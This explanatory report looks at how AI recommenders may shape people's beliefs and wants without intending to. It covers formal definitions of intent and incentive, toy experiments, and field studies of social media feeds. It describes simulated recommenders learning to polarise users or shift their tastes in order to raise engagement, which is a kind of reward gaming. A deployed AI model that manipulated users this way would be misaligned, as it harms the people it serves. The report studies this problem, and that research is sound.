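# Whether AI systems need intent to shape society: influence from incentives and influence from goal-directed systems

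## What does it mean for an AI system to influence people without intending to?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence people by choosing much of what they watch, answering their questions and setting some of the prices they pay. Influence here means any change an AI system causes in people's beliefs, preferences, behaviour or control over events, whether or not the change does harm and whether or not anybody wanted it.

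An AI system can change people in two ways. It may pursue a goal that is easier to reach if it changes them. Or it may have no such goal but change them anyway, because engineers, companies and customers kept choosing whichever version brought more clicks, approval or profit, and that version happened to change people. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters, and especially about whether harm that nobody intends could become catastrophic and permanent without an AI system that seeks power.

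Part of the difficulty is that the words "intend", "want" and "goal" come from human psychology and may fit software badly. The example of an imaginary video app helps to define them.

### A video app that ranks by watch time

The app shows an endless feed of short videos. For each user, a machine-learning model (the ranker) estimates how many minutes each video will keep that user watching, and the app puts the video with the highest estimate at the top. Every night the company retrains the ranker on the day's viewing records. Every few months it tests rival versions on separate groups of users and keeps the one that earns the most.

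Users care about enjoyment, news, companionship and rest after work. The company cannot easily measure these, so it optimises minutes of use. Minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of what people care about. A proxy can increase even when people get no more of what they care about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a viewer who adds to the minutes by continuing a long video series only because of the hours already spent on it.

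Optimisation pressure is the repeated selection of whatever scores best on some measure. In the app it can sit in three places:

- **A model that plans.** A sophisticated ranker might contain a model of how users change over time, calculate that two weeks of alarming clips turn a casual visitor into a nightly one, and pick clips accordingly.
- **A training process.** The ranker calculates nothing of the kind. Retraining simply preserves the adjustments that predicted minutes well. If alarming clips hold people's attention, the ranker ends up favouring alarming clips.
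- **A firm or a market.** The company keeps the version that earns most, and advertisers move to the app with the most viewers. A habit-forming version can win even if no model planned it and no training run rewarded habits.

The grouping is this report's own, though its parts are familiar in the field. For instance, Carroll and colleagues point out that a company that trains its system only on short-term measures may still push it towards long-term manipulation by repeatedly retraining and tuning it in ways that favour profit.

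### Incentives, and why they settle so little

Influence is a much wider category than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Few people would call a program manipulative for choosing a pupil's next mathematics exercise, even though it has a strong incentive to change what the pupil believes and would be useless without that incentive.

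Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion in being covert. People who know about an attempt to influence them and accept it are being persuaded; if they know about it and do not accept it, Carroll and colleagues call it coercion. Users of the video app know that something orders the feed, but most do not know what it optimises, and it is unclear how much ignorance makes influence covert. Deciding whether the feed harms users requires a baseline, which could be a feed in order of date, a competitor's app, or no app at all. Each comparison can give a different answer, and choosing among them is partly a value judgement.

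A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise the score used to train or select the system. Carroll and colleagues define incentives by the training score alone, but the wider definition used here also covers a company's choice between versions. Researchers often look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decision, through the things it affects, to the score. If a path runs from the decision through some feature of the user to the score, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over that feature. In the app, one path runs from the choice of video to the user's viewing habits and then to minutes watched, so the system has an incentive to shape those habits.

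The diagram describes the set-up but does not predict what the ranker will do. A system with an incentive to manipulate users may not do so, because it has too little data, training or capacity to find the behaviour that would score best, or because it settles on another strategy that scores fairly well. Engineers can also hide an incentive by training a system as though its outputs did not change its users. Manipulation is also possible without an incentive, since an untrained ranker with random settings could, by a very unlikely coincidence, show someone a sequence of clips that manipulates them.

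That second point is correct but matters little in practice. Carroll and colleagues themselves expect incentives in training to produce a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn. They also warn against looking for the incentive in the objective alone. A language model (a system trained to continue text) can learn manipulative phrasing from the novels and web pages in its training data, even though its objective, predicting the next word, sounds harmless.

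### Tests of intent

A system intends an effect if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour produces that effect and how the effect serves an objective. This definition closely follows Carroll and colleagues, who want to distinguish systems that reliably act on an incentive from systems that show the same behaviour by accident. They use the word without making any claim about minds or moral status. They concede that there is no agreed way to check whether a system is "planning", but they point to several candidate tests.

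*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguishes intended actions from intended outcomes. An agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects at least as much utility from the action as from any alternative. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result. Carroll and colleagues summarise only the definition of intended action, which is easy to satisfy. If estimated minutes count as the ranker's utility, the ranker intends its choice every time it puts the highest estimate first.

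Under the definition for outcomes, an agent performs action *a* in order to affect a set of outcomes if two conditions hold. First, if those outcomes were guaranteed to take the values that *a* would give them, an alternative action would be at least as good as *a*. Second, no smaller set of outcomes has this property.

For example, suppose a planning ranker predicts 60 minutes of viewing from an alarming clip and 40 from a cooking clip. The alarming clip makes the user anxious, and anxious users keep checking the app, which accounts for the extra 20 minutes. It also makes the user distrust strangers, which has no effect on viewing. If the user were going to be anxious whatever the app showed, the cooking clip would also yield 60 minutes and the ranker would have no reason to prefer the alarming clip, so the anxiety counts as intended. If the user were instead going to distrust strangers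 whatever the app showed, the cooking clip would still yield only 40 minutes and the ranker would still prefer the alarming clip, so the distrust is a side effect.

Whether a ranker counts as intending an effect depends on how the analyst describes the situation. If the analyst combines anxiety and distrust into a single variable, "alarmed", the ranker counts as intending both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of model in this way.

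Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account also has a flaw. It defines the value of an outcome that an agent intends as the best one the agent considers possible, even if the agent cannot bring it about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible result for watch time, but the recommender cannot cause it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues fix this by requiring that the agent's decision cause the outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

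They also offer a version that needs no access to a system's beliefs or utility, in which the tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the behaviour changes. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin right in front of it. The agent still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there, even though it had collected coins reliably in training. An agent trained with coins in many positions did change course. A good score on a measure is therefore weak evidence that a system intends what is being measured.

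Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees by its own estimate that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. The aim may be explicit, or it may be implicit if the agent had alternatives that it estimated were less likely to produce the result. An agent also intends the necessary steps towards a result it intends, so the planning ranker intends the user's anxiety on this account as well.

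The two accounts classify the distrust differently. If the planning ranker forecasts the distrust and shows the clip anyway, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the distrust unintended. Ashton adds a category of oblique intent, for side-effects that the agent regards as almost certain to accompany what it aims at. The standard example is a person who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money without wishing to kill the passengers. Read literally, Ashton's clause on implicit aims would even make the distrust directly intended, since the cooking clip was less likely to cause it. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), justifies the broader notion of intent on the grounds that a narrow one lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side-effects.

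An ordinary ranker, which estimates how many minutes a user will spend, does not intend to cause anxiety under either account. It predicts nothing about the user's state of mind, so it fails Ashton's test, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation can't hold anxiety fixed as an outcome because the ranker doesn't represent it. Some systems trained by trial and error are intermediate cases. Ashton notes that they never explicitly forecast the results of their actions, yet they plan implicitly, because later rewards feed back into the value they assign to earlier choices. When such a system tries random actions to learn, it can hardly intend the results.

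### Finding the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, or goal-directed system, as a system that would change its behaviour to still reach its goal if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, since it would set other prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would not change its shape to block a wider pipe.

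Suppose alarming clips begin to bore people. Today's ranker, with its settings frozen, would keep recommending them, so it is not an agent. With nightly retraining, the feed would move on to something else within days. The ranker together with its retraining is therefore an agent, and so is the company that would redesign the product. More generally, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training by trial and error as an agent but, in most cases, not the frozen system it produces. They argue that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A planning ranker that revised its plans during the evening in response to what people watched would count as an agent even without retraining.

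They apply the idea to a recommender that earlier work involving Tom Everitt, one of the co-authors, had judged safe. The recommender maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than real clicks, so it appeared to have no incentive to shift those opinions. But engineers commonly build such predictors from past click records. If they do so here, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions, which in turn change what the system recommends. On that reading, the recommender does influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

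The definitions disagree most sharply over the video app's retraining loop. The loop responds to how people react, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. But no part of it has to represent anxiety or reason about it, so it is hard to find intent there as Carroll and colleagues or Ashton define it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation could be evidence of planning, which seems right for a single model whose behaviour shifts to preserve its influence over somebody, but less convincing for a loop that discards yesterday's settings and keeps today's. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes, so the answer can change depending on whether the analyst considers only the ranker or the whole company.

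The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more relaxed view, the intentional stance. On this view, ascribing goals to something is a way of predicting it, and is justified to the extent that it makes the behaviour easier to understand. "The feed wants me to keep watching" predicts the feed's behaviour well, whichever of the three places the optimisation happens in. Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an alternative to Dennett's view or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett. If conditions change and alarming clips stop holding attention, the prediction fails for the frozen ranker but still works for the planning ranker. That persistence is one reason why writers on catastrophic risk worry more about goal-directed systems, which might also seek power because power helps with many goals.

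### Whose intent, and whose responsibility

If the ranker intends nothing, it does not follow that nobody is to blame. Carroll and colleagues state emphatically that their talk of a system's intent does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves in ways they did not foresee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a formal reason: they define blame without any reference to intention. The degree of blame for choosing *a* over an alternative *a′* is

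δ × (N − extra cost of *a′*) / N

where δ is how much more likely the bad outcome is under *a* than under *a′*, and the extra cost is zero if *a′* is no dearer than *a*. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses. Suppose ranking by minutes gives a heavy user a 10% chance of losing control of their viewing, and a gentler ranking gives 4%. Then δ is 0.06. If the gentler ranking costs the company 20 units more and N is 100, the degree of blame is 0.06 × 0.8, or 0.048 for each such user.

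Ignorance does not excuse the company either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst use the probabilities that someone ought to have had, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. Their formula gives an odder result when many companies compete. In their example, a fisherman who justifiably expects everyone else to overfish bears little blame for the stock's collapse, but the fishermen as a group bear nearly all of it. Companies that run video apps are in much the same position when each expects its rivals to chase watch time.

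Ashton observes that a person who uses software as a tool for a crime is guilty of the crime, but that legal responsibility becomes unclear when the software learns the harmful behaviour by itself, because software cannot commit a crime for its owner to be an accessory to. Some legal writers, including Krook (2025) in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discuss attributing intent to a system based on what its designers aimed for or could have foreseen.

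The phrase "intent alignment" also causes confusion. It describes an AI system that tries to do what its operator wants, so the intent it refers to is the operator's. Whether the system intends a given effect on users is a separate matter. If a company wants users to spend more time on its platform, and a ranking system that can plan tries to increase that time, the system is aligned with its operator's intent, and it may deliberately make users anxious in the process. If the company wants satisfied customers and uses time spent only as a proxy, the same system is misaligned, even though its effect on users could be identical.

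## How can an algorithm that makes no plans learn to change people?

The ordinary ranker in the video app has no model of how people change, so it cannot plan to change them. It can still learn to change them in whatever way raises its score, because retraining and version tests repeatedly select among variants, and a variant that has made its own users easier to keep engaged performs better in those tests. Researchers have reproduced this effect in toy problems and with simulated users.

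*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data or users that the system's own outputs cause. A news site causes such a shift when its inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers. Snowfall also shifts the data for a crash-prediction program trained on summer driving, but that shift is not auto-induced because the program did not cause it. A recommender can change the mix of people who use it or what its existing users want. Either change can make its predictions more accurate without making it any better at predicting, because people with narrow, settled tastes are easy to predict.

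Such shifts can be welcome. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it warns about. The shifts become a problem when designers want a system to get better at a task and it makes the task easier instead.

### Present, revealed, pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. They call it revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

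Suppose some kinds of reader on a news site are harder to predict than others. The site's recommender has an incentive to drive those readers away, because its accuracy would rise without them. If it learns only from the current reader's click, it gets no signal about who comes back tomorrow, so the incentive stays hidden. A process that compares whole recommenders after a month does get that signal. Even then, the recommender may never pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles repel which readers, or because changing readers' interests raises accuracy more.

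Hidden incentives are common in machine learning. For example, any model could score better by memorising the test questions, so engineers hide that incentive by keeping the questions out of training. Carroll and colleagues contrast hiding an incentive with removing it, such as by restricting what the system can do to people or by penalising influence heavily. Hiding is more fragile because the incentive remains in the set-up, and a seemingly unrelated change in training method can reveal it even if the measure of success stays the same.

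### A bad guess that pays

To show this, Krueger and colleagues built a test so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue the incentive if it is revealed. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, A and B, which both average zero. A has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely a number scatters around its average), and the learner cannot affect it. B has variance *v*, unless the learner's previous prediction for A was above 0.5, in which case B is exactly zero. The learner's loss is its squared error.

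The intended answer is zero for both numbers, which gives an expected error of 1 + *v* at each step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for A adds about 0.5², or 0.25, to its expected error on A. But from the next step on, it has no error on B, so its total is 1.25. The bad guess therefore lowers the total whenever *v* is more than 0.25. If *v* is 1, the expected error falls from 2 to 1.25. If *v* is 0.1, it rises from 1.1 to 1.25.

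Learners trained with gradient descent, the standard method, did not make this trade-off and passed the test. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current step. Moving the guess for A from 0.5 towards zero always reduces that error, and nothing in the calculation connects the guess to B's variance one step later.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. Many learners train in parallel. After a fixed interval, the outer loop ranks them by their error on the interval's last step, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly perturbs every learner's settings. A learner whose guess for A has risen above 0.5 has already flattened B by that last step, so it scores well and the outer loop copies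 it along with its bad guess.

Learners trained this way often failed when populations were large. Large populations are more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. The outer loop only ranked and copied learners, and neither it nor any learner calculated that a bad guess today would make tomorrow's task easier.

The video app's version tests have the same structure. Each version runs for months on its own group of users, so if a version builds habits, the benefit appears before the company compares results. But the pressure is probably much weaker, because a company that compares a handful of versions every few months has neither the large population nor the short intervals that produced failures in the toy test.

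### Cooperating with one's future self

Another test by Krueger and colleagues adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner that counts future rewards should cooperate, for an average of 0 rather than the −½ it would get by defecting. But the designers in this test want a myopic learner, one that counts only the present reward, because such a learner has no incentive to reshape its future. A learner therefore passes the test by defecting.

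The myopic learners defected without an outer loop, but many of them cooperated when population-based training was used as the outer loop. Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop acted after every step, so it cannot be explained only by the outer loop evaluating performance over a longer period than the learner does.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it is now receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation. In a population of cooperators, a learner that switches to defection earns ½ and gets copied, but in the next round it earns −½, the worst score in the group, and is due for replacement. This makes it hard for defection to take over.

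Control experiments supported both explanations. With a replacement outer loop that added up reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. Another experiment used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with no outer loop and no weight on future reward. The program still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeats its last move, it mostly records cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −½, so cooperating looks no worse than defecting. These runs needed a specially chosen starting condition, without which the program always learned to defect, but they show that setting the weight on future reward to zero does not guarantee a myopic system.

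Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up immediate reward in one copy has moved to another by the time the later reward arrives, so another learner receives it. In the video app, this would mean moving users between versions so often that no version kept the users it had changed. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

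### A toy news feed

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in that kind of article always goes up. The team ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

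The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

Accuracy alone would cause some of that drift, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topic they already like. So Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders under the outer loop shifted their users more than the others did, but at low accuracy they shifted them less. Apparently a recommender has to be fairly accurate to exploit the incentive.

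This is weaker evidence than the two small tests provide. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, and recommenders with no outer loop also caused plenty of it, so the experiment shows only that a change in training method can increase it. The result also depends on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests. In this experiment, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift that came with the outer loop. Once the copies of the site had drifted apart, a recommender that suited one audience no longer suited the next.

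### Drawing the incentive

Experiments like these find an incentive after a learner has acted on it. A causal influence diagram, with its arrows from decision to score, can reveal one beforehand. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive over some feature X precisely, with a thought experiment. Take the best available decision and leave all its other effects alone, but give X the value it would have had under a different decision *d*. The incentive exists if the expected score changes, whichever of the best policies the system follows:

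E[score with X as under *d*] ≠ E[score]

For the planning ranker with its alarming clip, this gives the same results as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intent. The ranker has an incentive to influence the user's anxiety, because the user would watch less if the clip left them calm, but no incentive to influence the user's distrust of strangers, which does not affect viewing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if no chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score, there is no such incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a chain, the incentive exists for some sets of numbers but not necessarily for all. Ward and colleagues connect this to intent, showing that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of chain runs through that outcome.

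Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the method to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error to maximise total reward over time. A naive diagram contains only the recommendations, the record of clicks and the reward. It omits what users are privately interested in. Two students may have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the photographs, and they will respond differently to an article about national politics. Once the diagram includes those hidden interests, two kinds of chain appear:

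- recommendation → recorded click → reward
- recommendation → user's later interests → later recorded click → later reward

Designers want the recommender to use the upper chain. The lower chain gives it an incentive to change the user, and that incentive is hard to remove because a recommender that could not learn from users' responses would be useless.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Its diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws a diagram must already know what causes what.

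### Recommenders that look further ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether a program would use the lower chain. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum probability of 75%. The program again used Q-learning, but this time its task was to maximise clicks over all 30 recommendations, so each recommendation's effect on later clicks counted.

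The program learned to polarise four of the five simulated users. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. This raised the expected number of clicks over the whole session. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so each right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks, but once the user is maximally polarised, each left-wing article gains 0.35. The program did the reverse with right-wing users and made no such attempt with the centrist, whom it could not polarise. It used the same approach on four users who had not appeared in training.

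A crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best-performing source earned about as many clicks as the manipulative policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as well. It may also be good news, since a company that chose the less manipulative policy would lose few clicks.

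In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the preference shifts that recommenders cause and train against them. Their simulated users have tastes that lie on a circle, start near 130 degrees and become more predictable near 80 and 270. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement moved almost all users' tastes to one spot. A myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

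To judge the result, they scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time (ordinary engagement), their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for how people change "naturally". The penalised recommenders were trained on all three scores, weighted equally, and the others on engagement alone.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes | Sum |
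|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run recommender has the highest engagement and the lowest sum. The items its users chose had slightly negative value by the users' initial tastes. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the penalised system was trained on that sum. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but few companies would consider a drop of that size slight.

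A real company could not look up its users' tastes, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Recommenders trained and evaluated with this model were ranked correctly, but the model overestimated the sum for the unpenalised long-run recommender, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like that.

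### Can designers take the incentive away?

Making a recommender short-sighted removes some incentives for influence but may create others, so it is not a reliable fix, even though looking ahead made matters worse in that simulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Suppose a user initially hates conspiracy videos, so the first one loses the system 100 points, but it converts the user and each later one gains 100. The system comes out ahead by the third video, but if it looks only one step ahead, it will never show the first. Clickbait, by contrast, wins a click today and loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system favours it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

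*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more precise approach. Designers first mark part of the world, such as users' political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. They then train the system on a modified score that counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part. To compute this score, they simulate the action but set users' beliefs to what they would have been under some default action, so changing those beliefs does not raise the score.

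Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent trained on the modified score, with the person's position marked as delicate, takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short route, because it still responds to where the person is but doesn't move them to gain points.

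The method demands a lot from designers. They need:

- a causal diagram that separates the delicate part from the rest, which involves a moral choice about what counts as delicate;
- a default for how people would change anyway;
- some way to observe or model states of mind;
- a good simulation or strong assumptions, because for effects over several steps experiments alone cannot isolate the influence that runs along one path.

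Choosing a default is also difficult. The 2022 penalty uses "natural" tastes as its default, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues criticise both proposals on this point. They argue that tying a system to how people would have changed without it gives up on helping them change for the better, and can leave harmful incentives in place. In a case they borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his natural preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

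Even with all of this in place, the method protects people only if their beliefs are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing those beliefs do them little damage. Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger's news feed 100 times with users' interests marked as delicate. Interests drifted less, accuracy barely fell and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate. Changing a recommender's incentives can't prevent all of the drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Their interests still drifted under the new objective, and drifted somewhat even when the feed chose articles at random.

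Newer simulations show the same effect. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models play 50 film viewers whose recommender offers only action and horror. As they scrolled, they tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages, and most other genres lower. The recommender had learned no strategy, so exposure alone was enough to shift their ratings, at least for language models acting as viewers.

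Exposure may not affect real people this way. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a review of research on how recommenders affect behaviour, warns that simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold outside them, while platform policies and short observation periods constrain experiments on real users. The simulations also differ in how they assume people respond to a feed. Krueger's simulated users come to like whatever it shows them, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated partisans become more opposed to it. Only field studies of real feeds can show which of these responses, if either, is realistic.

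## Have recommendation feeds changed what people believe and want?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument that recommendation feeds have changed what people believe and want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a feed built to maximise clicks does best by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push users towards the extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

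The argument combines three claims:

- Feeds change what people see.
- What people see in their feeds changes what they believe or want.
- The algorithm causes this change because changed people give it a better score.

Researchers can see how ranking affects what people are shown by comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one. To find out whether the feed changes what people believe and want, they have to assign different feeds at random and survey the users afterwards. It is much harder to show that the change happened because it improved the algorithm's score, since that takes evidence about how a company trained or chose the algorithm.

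### What engagement ranking shows people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in mixed order.

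The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and a shift of 0.1 moves an average case from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.)

Users said they wanted the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly more than the most recent tweets overall, but they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so time spent was a poor proxy for what users said they valued in political content. Asking users directly also has a drawback, because when Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan mainly by dropping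 tweets from the other political side.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in data from the summer of 2023, comparing the first 100 posts in several hundred users' ranked and chronological feeds. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3% more likely.

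It is therefore well established that feeds change what people see. These comparisons may understate the effect, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too.

### Turning the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that this changed the content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable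 effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, which Guess and colleagues had not reported, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The changes were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the fall affected about 50 of its 90 days.

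This matters most for the original finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency changes may explain much of that gap, although the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta has not published the exact timing of most of the changes. According to Courthouse News, *Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original team. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Their finding on attitudes still stands, but it describes what happened when people stopped using an algorithm that Meta had temporarily changed to limit untrustworthy content.

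Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason why turning an algorithm off may reveal little. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the 3,759 who had started with the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect, even though this group was three times as large.

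The likely explanation is that people who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. If they had gone back to chronological feeds at the end, those feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows the accounts it promotes, so turning it off has less effect than turning it on. If this is right, the Meta experiment can't show what Facebook's algorithm had done to its users before 2020.

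The two groups on X had chosen their original feeds, though, and may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure. The shift also doesn't match Russell's prediction very well. Opinions moved in one political direction, mostly among Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

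### Slanted videos and hostile posts

Critics have often accused YouTube of radicalising its viewers. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, running four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of the site they had built. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants saw two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others saw three from the side they had just watched and one from the other.

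The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Attitudes hardly changed. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The videos themselves could persuade people, since moderates' opinions depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative.

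Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become steadily more extreme, and that recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate. But sessions lasted only 23 minutes on average, so the study can't rule out effects from years of viewing, effects on a small number of vulnerable people, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm.

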